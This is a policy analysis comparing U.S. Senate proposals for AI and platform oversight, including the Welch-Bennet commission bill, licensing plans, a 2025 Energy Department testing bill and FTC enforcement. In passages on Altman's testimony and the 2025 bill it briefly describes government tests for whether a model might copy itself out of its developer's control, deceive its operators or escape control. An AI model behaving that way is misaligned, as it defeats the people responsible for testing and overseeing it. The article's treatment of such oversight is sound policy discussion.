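# Peter Welch's Proposed Digital and AI Commission Compared with Other Senate Plans for AI Oversight

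## The first Welch-Bennet bill: an expert commission for digital platforms, 2022 to 2024

The Digital Platform Commission Act is a proposed U.S. law that would create a federal agency to regulate online platforms and, in its later versions, artificial intelligence. Two Democrats, Peter Welch of Vermont and Michael Bennet of Colorado, introduced it in 2022 and again in 2023, and it died in committee both times. In September 2026 they published a much stronger version, under which a commission would review the most capable AI models before release. Rival Senate plans would require licenses for advanced AI or for the largest platforms. Another option is to rely on existing agencies, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition across most of the economy.

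Some of these plans are bills, whose text becomes law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Others are frameworks, which outline principles but leave the legislative text to be written later, so nobody can yet check their definitions or deadlines. The Welch-Bennet plan has been a bill from the start. It would create an independent commission, a federal agency run by several members with fixed terms and partly shielded by its design from the president's control.

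An agency's tools differ mainly in when the government acts. In rulemaking, an agency uses power Congress gave it to write binding rules after public notice and comment. Licensing requires a company to have government permission before it does something, and the agency can refuse or withdraw that permission. In pre-clearance review, officials examine a single AI model before release and can hold it back. After-the-fact enforcement starts only once a company has broken a law or caused harm. The 2022 and 2023 bills combine rulemaking with after-the-fact enforcement but include neither licensing nor pre-clearance review.

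### The commission and its powers

Bennet introduced the Senate bill on May 12, 2022, and Welch, then a member of the House, introduced a House version a week later, according to LegiScan's *US HB7858* (2022). Welch moved to the Senate in January 2023, and that May he and Bennet introduced a revised version, S. 1671, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023).

Under that text, the president would appoint five commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and name one of them chair. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The bill has no for-cause removal clause, which would let the president dismiss a commissioner only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. Later court cases put the value of such clauses in doubt. The commission would give hiring priority to people with a background in computer science,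 data science and technology policy, keep a research office of at least 20 employees, and could train unpaid volunteers to watch for violations. Its authorized budget would start at $100 million and rise to $500 million a year from fiscal 2027.

The commission would cover nearly any online service that acts as an intermediary for users in the United States, except news organizations and small businesses. It would regulate these services "consistent with the public interest, convenience, and necessity," a long-standing standard in American broadcasting law. Congress would give it seven purposes, including competition, consumer protection, a "marketplace of ideas" with diverse views, and algorithms that are fair, transparent and safe.

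Much of the detailed work would fall to an 18-member Code Council, with six members representing platforms, six from public interest groups and universities, and six technical experts. The commission can start a "code process" on its own initiative, after a petition from the public or a company, or after a vote of the Council. The Council then gathers evidence in public and, 180 to 360 days after the process starts, votes on whether to recommend a code of conduct or technical standard. The commission takes comments for 45 to 90 days, then adopts, rejects or amends the draft and publishes its reasons. A code gains legal force only when the commission turns it into a rule through ordinary rulemaking. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023), from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet, a sponsor, describes the 45 to 90 days as the commission's deadline for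 a decision, but the bill applies that limit only to the comment period. A code could therefore take well over a year. The commission may also write rules without the Council.

Stricter rules would apply to a "systemically important digital platform." The commission must designate a platform as one if it meets four conditions:

- it is open to the public on one side;
- it has significant engagement among users, for instance through groups or shared posts;
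- it does business mainly across state or national borders;
- it has significant nationwide economic, social or political impacts, a phrase the commission would define by rule.

The bill lists requirements that the commission could impose on these platforms: audits and explanations of algorithms, regular public risk assessments of harmful content, data portability, and access for outside researchers. Within 180 days of the confirmation of a third commissioner, the commission "shall determine whether" to write such rules, and it could lawfully reject all of them. By contrast, this part of the bill requires the commission to issue an age-appropriate design code for children, which would ban certain design features and data practices, and to begin work on age verification standards.

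The bill would let the commission order a company to stop a violation or compensate victims. A platform that knowingly broke the law would owe civil penalties, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The commission would set the amount, up to a yearly cap of 15 percent of the platform's global revenue in the preceding year. State attorneys general and people who claim they were harmed could also sue in federal court.

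### What the 2023 version added on AI

The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022) already included most of these provisions, including the five members, the Council, the penalty cap and the budget. But it defined an "algorithmic process" as software that decides how a platform presents information to users, as in a news feed or search ranking. The 2023 text extends the term to software that makes decisions or generates content. It also widens "digital platform" to include services that offer users "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes," a description that fits chatbots. It adds algorithm audits and explainability to the list of possible rules, and it introduces the mandatory provisions on children and a finding that generative AI threatens to magnify the harms of social media.

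That finding shows that in 2023 the sponsors saw AI as something that would worsen the existing problems of platforms. They added it to a bill whose central category was still based on users posting to one another.

### Where the design came from

The bill took much of its vocabulary from Harold Feld, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge. *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (Feld, 2019) defined platforms as internet services with several sides, at least one of them open to the public. It proposed measuring a platform's dominance by the "cost of exclusion", or how much a person or business loses when shut out of it. Both ideas reappear in the bill's test for systemic importance. Public Knowledge said that Welch's House bill drew on concepts from Feld's book.

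The Code Council has a different origin. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, proposed it with two co-authors in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, 2020). They argued that after-the-fact enforcement lets fast-moving companies behave as they like until the government catches up, while traditional utility regulation is too rigid for software. They proposed writing rules the way industries write technical codes, as sprinkler makers and insurers began to do for fire safety in 1895, and adding a government agency that can enforce them. Wheeler had helped create a voluntary consumer code for mobile phone companies, and knew that each company in effect held a veto and that nobody could force a company to follow the code. This is why the agency can act alone if the Council fails.

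Wheeler and colleagues also wanted the agency to apply two old common-law principles: the duty of care, which requires reasonable steps to prevent harm to others, and the duty to deal, which limits a business's freedom to refuse customers. The bill endorses both "insofar as those principles are relevant and practical." But it gives industry a third of the Council's seats, rather than the half that Wheeler and colleagues proposed in their 2020 paper.

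### Welch's case and Bennet's

The two sponsors agree on most things but argue differently. Welch started with platforms' effect on democracy. In a May 2022 statement archived by Vote Smart, he said that platforms' decisions affect the economy, public health and democracy, usually without government oversight, and that a strong regulator could protect children. The accompanying announcement accused the companies of amplifying conspiracy theories and disinformation for revenue.

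A year later, Welch gave a fuller account at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. According to the U.S. Senate record of May 16, 2023, Welch had concluded after serving in both chambers that Congress cannot keep up with the speed of technology and that "we absolutely have to have an agency." He said disinformation was in many ways the biggest threat because it "goes to the core of our capacity for self-governing." He cited the commissions that Congress created for the railroads and for Wall Street. He also granted that regulation can become cumbersome, said that Congress would have to define and limit the agency's work, and asked the witnesses what could go wrong with such an agency.

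In the same exchange, Welch said that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a license and added, "You don't build an AI system without getting a license that gets tested independently." The bill that Welch and Bennet introduced two days later has no such requirement. The word "licensee" appears in it once, in a passage on investigation reports that closely follows the FCC's founding statute.

By the end of October 2023, Welch was citing a broad set of problems. At a Brookings Institution panel covered in TechTarget's *Senators defend new federal agency for tackling big tech*, he named privacy, children's mental health, competition and small businesses, and predicted that the industry's dominance would win the proposal support in red and blue states alike. At a Commerce subcommittee hearing in May 2024, according to *Welch Highlights Need for Independent Tech Agency to Protect Small Business*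 (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2024), he asked how a "mom and pop business" could afford to comply with a national data security standard. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute answered that the standard should be strong but allow flexibility for businesses of different sizes. Welch then argued that even the technology experts in Congress could not follow every new method of hacking, but that a properly staffed digital commission could.

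Bennet relied more on history and on America's rivals. In *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), an announcement from his Senate office, he called the leading technology companies among the most powerful in human history and warned against letting China or the European Union write the rules for them. The announcement cited as precedents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of 1906, the FCC of 1934 and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 financial crisis. It also argued that the FTC and the Justice Department can only react to individual cases. The two senators held similar views on AI. Bennet told the Brookings audience that "This can't just be about AI," because Congress first had to admit that it had failed to regulate social media.

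### The objections

When Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, the first concern was regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. According to the U.S. Senate record, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that an agency might only appear to act, while its paperwork shut out every company too small to handle it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and preferred to let injured people sue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, feared that companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

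The bill addresses part of this criticism. Platforms would hold a minority of seats on the Council, which could only make recommendations. Its other members could not have significant financial interests in the industry unless the commission granted a waiver for minimal ones. The bill also includes the right to sue that Hawley wanted, though only for breaches of the act and its rules. After five years, an independent panel would advise Congress on whether the commission should continue. But industry would always hold either the chair or the vice chair of the Council, and the bill adds no limits beyond general federal ethics law on the jobs commissioners may take after they leave. Blumenthal's point is harder to answer, because an authorized budget is only a ceiling and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

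Critics objected most sharply to control over speech. Techdirt's *Everyone's Got Terrible Regulations For Internet Companies* rejected the comparison with the FDA, arguing that regulating social media means regulating speech and that even the FCC has a narrow mandate tied to issues such as scarce airwaves. MediaPost noted that the First Amendment protects distributing offensive speech as well as publishing it. It cited the Stanford scholar Daphne Keller, who expected laws on amplification algorithms to face "major uphill battles" but did not consider them automatically unconstitutional. RealClearMarkets' *A Federal Digital Platform Commission Is a 'Cure' Worse Than the Disease* (2023) complained that platforms already remove too much in the name of fighting misinformation, and opposed giving a federal agency authority over the subject.

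Feld had already answered this kind of argument. Feld wrote that the First Amendment calls for considerable caution but does not forbid every law against harassing or fraudulent content, and that pressing companies to adopt "voluntary" codes can also lead to soft censorship. Feld wanted Congress to make the hard choices about content, but the bill leaves many of them to the commission. It lists disinformation and hate speech among the harms of platforms, and it allows for risk assessments of "harmful content" without defining the term. The critics have the stronger argument on that part of the bill. Their case is much weaker against data portability or merger review, which do not depend on what anyone posts.

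Others thought the mandate was too broad. RealClearPolicy's *The Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be a Big Mistake* (2022) objected to an agency that could regulate virtually every aspect of platforms under threat of fines worth 15 percent of revenue, and predicted serious damage to innovation. Before the bill existed, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2021) had argued that regulation suits industries such as electric power, where companies share a technology and have similar market relationships, and that the big digital platforms are too unlike one another. The bill's response is to make the commission tailor its rules to the size and dominance of particular platforms and to let it exempt whole classes of them. Wheeler and colleagues add that companies call detailed rules stifling and general ones uncertain, and that accepting both complaints would leave no regulation. This is a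 good reply to the companies, but it does not really answer Hovenkamp's objection that one agency would be regulating several industries at once.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about fishing vessels, created a delegation problem for the bill. Judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading. That is awkward for a bill that relies on words such as "fair," "safe" and "harmful." The bill's best defense is that, as Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote in the majority opinion, Congress may expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and courts must then respect that delegation within its limits. The bill gives the commission this power for "significant nationwide economic, social, or political impacts." For "fair" and "safe," it only tells the commission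 to promote or ensure them, so a company challenging an ambitious rule would start with those terms.

The bill never came to a vote. Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) predicted that Republicans would be hard to persuade to support a new agency, and S. 1671 never gained a sponsor beyond its original two. In January 2024, Welch and Bennet joined Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, who had introduced a rival commission bill, in asking the Senate majority leader for a new technology agency of some kind.

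### A test case: one developer, one new model

The plans are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical company. This AI developer had $20 billion in global revenue the previous year and has 150 million monthly users in the United States, most of whom use its chatbot. It is about to release its most capable model. The example assumes that the 2023 bill has become law and the commissioners are in office.

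Nothing in the act would delay the release. The developer would need no license and would have no statutory duty to test the model, notify the commission or publish a risk assessment. The commission could require the developer to provide information about the model. It could also order a company to refrain from conduct that "will violate" the act, which is the closest the text comes to a power to stop a launch. But until the commission had written rules on AI safety, there would be little for a new model to violate, and so little basis for such an order.

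The developer might not even count as a digital platform. In their summary, the sponsors describe the bill as covering services that connect consumers with each other "or" with a provider of goods and services, but the bill's definition joins those two conditions with "and." Read literally, the definition excludes a chatbot whose users never interact with one another, even though the sponsors added a phrase about algorithmically generated content to cover AI. The developer's lawyers would certainly raise this point, though a court might well follow the bill's evident purpose instead of its literal wording.

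Designation as systemically important is even more doubtful, because it requires significant engagement among users. Group chats or a public feed of shared creations might be enough. A plain question-and-answer service with 150 million users probably would not qualify, however powerful its model, and so would not face the audits and public risk assessments that the commission might impose on designated platforms. The commission could try to regulate such a service through its general rulemaking power, and could choose to apply the children's design code to the developer.

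If the developer came under the rules and knowingly broke them, its penalties for a year could reach 15 percent of its revenue, or $3 billion. Once the developer was designated, the commission could also require it to file annual reports. The fine for a late report would be $10,000 a day for the first 30 days, then a daily amount set by the commission, up to 1 percent of the developer's global revenue, or $200 million.

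## Two licensing plans: Blumenthal-Hawley and Warren-Graham, 2023 to 2025

Within four months of the May 2023 hearing, two other pairs of senators had proposed licensing, which the Welch-Bennet bill lacks. In July, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to license very large technology companies. Blumenthal and Hawley followed in September with a framework to license the development of certain AI models. The two plans differ most in how they would treat companies that are either very large or technically advanced, but not both. A fifty-person laboratory with a very powerful model would need a license under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework but not under the Warren-Graham bill. A giant online marketplace with no advanced AI would need one only under the Warren-Graham bill.

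### Altman's proposal and IBM's answer

The best-known request for licensing came from Altman, whose company would have needed a license. Asked at the May hearing which rules he would write, he first proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards that tested for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control. He did not want to burden small start-ups or open-source projects, whose developers publish their models for anyone to download and alter.

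Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed. She asked for "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI that would be strictest where a mistake could hurt people most. When Graham asked whether the country should have an agency for AI, she said she did not think so, and that Congress should build on existing regulators.

The two witnesses disagreed about whether the danger comes from how a model is used or from what it can do. If it comes from the use, a model needs strict rules when it screens job applicants but hardly any when it writes advertisements, and licensing the model regulates the wrong thing. Altman's proposal makes sense only if some abilities are dangerous no matter who has them, because rules about uses would then come too late.

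### The 2023 framework

Blumenthal and Hawley agreed with Altman on the license and with IBM on some of the uses. Their plan, about a page long, is archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). It would create an independent oversight body and require companies to register with it if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) interpreted this to mean that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4.

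To hold a license, a developer would have to give the licensing body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting of adverse incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for a license. It would also run a public database where consumers and researchers could look up models and any serious failures. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules meant to limit regulatory capture and the movement of officials into industry jobs.

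The framework also includes the lawsuits that Hawley favored. If a company's AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognize, the oversight body could act against the company, and injured people could sue it. Congress would also clarify that AI is not covered by Section 230, the provision of a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. There is a good argument that Section 230 never covered chatbots' answers, since chatbots write those answers themselves, but an explicit exclusion would spare victims years of litigation over the question.

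Beyond licensing, the framework would require developers to disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety, and would give people a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Companies using AI for consequential decisions would have to offer human review. Export controls would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.

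The Blumenthal-Hawley framework leaves most of a company's basic legal questions unanswered. It does not define how capable a model must be to count as "sophisticated." It also does not specify whether a developer needs the license before training a model or only before releasing it, or whether one license covers the company or each model needs its own. The heading uses the term "licensing regime," but the sentence below it would only require companies to "register." The framework includes no grounds for refusing or withdrawing a license, no fines, no deadlines and no budget. Its example of a sophisticated model, GPT-4, is also outdated as a benchmark, since anyone can now download more capable models for free.

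Such gaps are normal for a framework, and Blumenthal hoped to fill them with a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of 2023 (Inside Privacy, 2023). The proposal took two years and no longer included a licensing requirement.

### The 2025 bill: testing without a license

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). This bill also dropped the independent oversight body. It would put the Department of Energy in charge instead, and the energy secretary works for the president. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to set up a program to test advanced AI systems.

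The bill replaces "sophisticated" with a numerical threshold, covering any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system must take part in the program and, on request, give the department the information it needs. This may include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves). Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and publishing an open-source model counts as deployment. A violator would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no upper limit.

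The department would run classified tests, with teams acting as skilled attackers, and give each participant a report on the risks it found. It would look for signs that a system might deceive its operators, escape their control or help an adversary build weapons. Some definitions are very loose. For example, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction," which on its face covers minor errors such as a chatbot writing three paragraphs when asked for two.

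The program is not a licensing system, because developers do not apply for anything, the tests have no pass mark, and no official has to approve a release. A company that took part and supplied everything the department asked for could lawfully release a model that did very badly in the tests. The bill mentions licensing only as one of the subjects on which the secretary must send Congress recommendations, within 360 days and then every year. The program must also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

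Still, the department would have more power than this suggests, because the bill does not define "participate" or say when a developer has done enough of it. A secretary who wanted to delay a launch could keep asking for materials, and a developer that launched anyway would be taking a risk. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme and said it was certain to become an active one, which is too strong because any license would need another act of Congress. The *Review* also pointed out that the bill provides no new funding, a serious problem for a program that depends on people who can break into the world's best models.

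The computing threshold is a bigger weakness. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so the bill would not have covered them. Better algorithms let developers get more out of each operation, so a fixed threshold misses more every year. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

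### Warren and Graham: a license for size

Warren and Graham instead targeted companies like Facebook, Google and Amazon, which they accused of crushing competitors, exploiting personal data and failing to protect children. Their bill, S. 2597, would create an independent, bipartisan commission to enforce rules on competition, privacy, content moderation and national security. The FTC and the Justice Department could also enforce the new law, according to *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from Senator Warren's office. The three would need a way to divide cases, as the FTC and the Justice Department already have for mergers.

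The license is meant to make companies obey the other rules. The Milken Institute, an economic think tank, described it as a type of enforcement and called the bill the first to outline a licensing approach for dominant technology firms. Lenhart (2023) explained the procedure in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*. The commission would contain an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. A platform would need a license once it passed a size test based on monthly active users and net annual sales. Each year, its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would jointly certify that it was following the rules. The procedure does not include examining new products before they go on sale.

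The bill's rules could change how the largest companies sell AI. As Lenhart read the bill, the commission might stop Google from giving apps that use its own language model faster performance on Android phones, or from selling the model only in a bundle with cloud services. The ban on conflicts of interest might force Google, Amazon and Microsoft to spin off their cloud businesses. Unlike the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, the bill would not require platforms to publish details of their training data or open their data to outside researchers.

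On paper, losing the license is the most severe penalty in any of these plans, because the company could no longer operate the platform. In a one-page summary, *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023), Senator Graham's office warns that platforms would risk this "if they repeatedly violate the law." But under the bill itself, the licensing office could revoke a license only for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had harmed users, employees or others, and only if the company had done nothing to address it. A company that made some effort to fix the problem would probably keep its license. Regulators would also hesitate to shut down a service that millions of people and small businesses depend on, so the threat is weaker than it looks.

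LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records only one action on the bill, its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and Warren and Graham do not appear to have reintroduced it.

### Whom would a license protect?

Microsoft was the other large company to ask for licenses in 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, testified in support of them on September 12 at a hearing announced in *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023). That spring, Microsoft had proposed licenses for highly capable models and the data centers that run them, so that officials would have a second place to check. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group worried about catastrophic accidents and misuse, went further and drafted a model bill in 2024. The bill would have required permits for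 the most capable systems, with a quick exemption for tools that plainly posed no such danger.

The licensing plans relied on the same reasoning. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a fine after the attack does very little good, and a court cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Someone therefore has to check the model before its release, and the company that profits from the release should not be the only one checking.

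Opponents noted that OpenAI and Microsoft were among those asking for licensing. Getting a license takes money and time, and both companies have plenty of lawyers, while a start-up may have none. IBM made this argument in September 2023, when it opposed any AI licensing regime and favored open development. IBM had a commercial interest, since it sells services built on open models, but that does not make the argument wrong. Lenhart also called barriers to new entrants a common criticism of plans that certify products by risk.

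The criticism that licensing protects incumbents applies more to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework than to the Warren-Graham plan. Warren and Graham would license only companies that are already dominant, so a start-up could grow for years without needing a license. If anything, their plan would put incumbents at a disadvantage. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework has no exemption for small companies, so a five-person firm with a facial recognition product would need the same four compliance programs as Microsoft.

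Supporters can fairly reply that the paperwork hardly matters to the few companies at the very top, because training a frontier model already costs so much, but it does matter to the facial recognition firm and to a developer who takes an open model and improves it. Altman suggested exempting small companies. Any exemption that protects competition gives up some safety, however, because a safety license is supposed to catch small companies with dangerous models, and cheaper training makes such companies more likely.

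Open-source developers have another problem under the framework. They cannot control a model after publishing it, yet they might have to report incidents involving copies they have never seen. The 2025 bill is clearer but no less strict. Its duties apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, so a university group that retrained a very large open model might have to join the Energy Department's program. Such cases would be uncommon only because the bill's threshold is high.

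Neel Guha and co-authors, mostly at Stanford, raised a more practical doubt in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a study of whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could work for AI. An official who grants licenses needs a standard to apply, but researchers had not agreed on how to measure whether a general-purpose model is safe. Agencies were also short of people who could make the judgment. The goals of regulation also conflict, since strict control over who may build a model can leave the market to fewer companies. Given these problems, the 2025 bill looks like a sensible retreat, because it would collect test results first and let Congress decide about licenses afterwards. Until Congress decided, however, the department could find a serious danger and have no clear power to stop the release.

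Some of the companies have since changed their positions. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous," which is hard to reconcile with his request for licensing two years earlier. Anthropic, whose chief executive also testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023, now wants the government to have more power than Congress was offering. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that government should have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of a model that poses catastrophic risks, with penalties tied to global revenue.

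Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 2025 bill's threshold, and only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. They would exempt the university group, but also any small developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

### The test case under each plan

The imaginary developer, with its $20 billion in annual revenue, is again about to release its new model.

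Under the 2023 framework, the company would certainly need a license, because its model is general-purpose and far more capable than GPT-4. It would have to test the model before deployment, report incidents afterwards and submit to audits. The senators never specified whether a license would cover a company or a single model, so it is unclear whether the oversight body could hold back this one. A developer in good standing could release the model immediately under a company license, but would have to wait for a new license if each model needed its own. Either way, people harmed by the model could sue, and the company could not rely on Section 230.

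Under the 2025 bill, a developer's obligations depend on the number of operations used to train its model. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to join the Energy Department's program and supply the weights and other materials on request, but could then release the model regardless of the test results. If training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the developer would have no obligations to the department, even if the model were the most capable in the world.

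If the model is covered and the developer refuses to take part but releases it, the developer would owe at least $90 million after 90 days. That is 0.45 percent of its annual revenue and less than 2 percent of what it earns in those 90 days. A court could impose more, since $1 million a day is the minimum, but a company racing a competitor might well decide to pay. The bill does not provide for a court order to halt the release. Under the 2023 Welch-Bennet bill, the same company could owe up to $3 billion a year for knowingly breaking rules.

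The Warren-Graham bill probably treats a chatbot company as a platform, even if the company only makes AI. The bill's definition names digital assistants, and it includes services that let users make "searches or queries that access or display a large volume of information." Lenhart thought this part would likely cover generative AI tools. Unlike the definition in the Welch-Bennet bill, the Warren-Graham definition does not require users to deal with one another.

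It is less certain that the developer would count as a dominant platform. It has 150 million users, but its sales are a fraction of those of the companies Warren and Graham had in mind, which each take in more than $100 billion a year. If it met the size test, it would need a license to operate, and its three top executives would have to vouch for its compliance every year. It could still release the new model on schedule without testing it or notifying the commission. If it did not meet the size test, it would need no license but would still owe its users the bill's duty of care, which applies to commercial companies of any size and forbids designs likely to cause physical, economic or psychological injury.

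A developer that had no chatbot and sold its model only to other businesses would have a better argument that it doesn't run a platform. Its customers would answer the public's queries, so they would need the license, if anyone did.

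## Relying on the FTC and other existing agencies, 2023 to 2026

Congress could also leave AI to existing agencies, without creating a commission or a license. The sponsors of the two commission bills rejected that option in their January 2024 letter to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. "Piecemeal efforts to regulate technology have failed," Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) wrote. They argued that separate policies on privacy, competition, national security and online safety would leave gaps in enforcement, and that very rich companies would exploit any division of oversight among agencies. They wanted one agency to watch the whole industry continuously.

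The senators gave no example of a case that had fallen between two agencies' jurisdictions, and they did not discuss any agency's staff or legal powers. Bennet had complained in 2022 that the FTC can only react to individual cases. The FTC's procedures and its record on AI largely support his complaint.

### How an FTC case works

The FTC's main tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts and unfair methods of competition. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Both tests apply regardless of the technology, so a false claim about a chatbot breaks the law just as one about a vitamin does.

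Investigators begin by demanding documents and testimony. If the commissioners find "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. Most companies then settle and accept an order that typically lasts 20 years. A company that fights the complaint goes before an administrative law judge and can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. This can take several years, and the usual result is an order to stop the illegal conduct.

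A company that violates Section 5 for the first time usually owes no civil penalty. Congress authorized penalties mainly for violations of existing orders, certain FTC rules and a few statutes, such as the one on children's online privacy. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 that carried no fine, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

Refunds to consumers have also become harder to win. For decades the FTC obtained them by suing directly in federal court, under a provision that authorizes injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this provision does not allow courts to award money. The case involved a payday lender that lower courts had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC can still seek refunds from a company that broke a specific rule. Otherwise, the agency must first win an administrative case and then show that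 a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Selling fake AI investment schemes might well meet that standard, but testing a model too little before releasing it probably would not.

Writing a rule would solve part of this problem, because the FTC can seek penalties for a first violation. But a 1975 law requires the agency to publish an advance notice, show that the practice is prevalent and offer an informal hearing before it can finish a consumer protection rule. Its relatively uncontroversial rule against impersonating businesses and government offices took from December 2021 to February 2024. In August 2022, the FTC also began work on a much more contested rule about commercial surveillance and data security, but it had not proposed a text when the administration changed in January 2025.

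### The FTC's record on AI

In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after alleging that the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In September 2024 it announced five cases about AI products. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. Three others were against sellers who promised that AI would help customers earn a steady income from online stores.

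The commissioners split 3 to 2 on the fifth case, against a writing tool called Rytr. The majority objected that the tool could produce detailed product reviews with no basis in the user's experience. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented, became chairman in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to direct the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation, and in December 2025 the agency set the Rytr order aside. There is a respectable argument for doing so, since Rytr had not posted any fake reviews itself. Still, the order was meant to last 20 years and ended after about one because the agency's leadership had changed, not because new facts had emerged about the product.

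Under Ferguson the FTC also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test these products for harm to children. The orders were part of a study, in which the FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

None of these actions dealt with the dangerous abilities of a frontier model. The FTC, which had 1,123 employees in 2021, also has to cover all its other work on a budget of about $427 million for fiscal 2027. The 2023 Welch-Bennet bill would authorize a larger budget for digital platforms alone, so the senators had a stronger case on funding than the one they made in their letter.

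### The president's control over commissioners

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The FTC Act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The dismissals made it harder for supporters of a new commission to claim that it would be independent of the White House, as the FTC was supposed to be.

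On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, the majority held, he must be able to remove the officials who use it at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from such removal.

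The Court left open whether its ruling applies to the Federal Reserve and to offices that hold no executive power. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that bodies within the legislative branch may also be exempt. An expert council that only makes recommendations might have a plausible claim to an exemption, but an agency that fines companies or holds back their models from release would not.

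The 2023 Welch-Bennet bill contains no for-cause removal clause, so the ruling does not invalidate any part of it. But courts had sometimes read such protection into laws that gave commissioners fixed terms, and the sponsors can no longer hope for that. A president could dismiss all five members of Welch's commission on the first day in office. The limit of three members from one party would not guarantee seats for anyone outside the president's party, because a president can leave the remaining seats empty.

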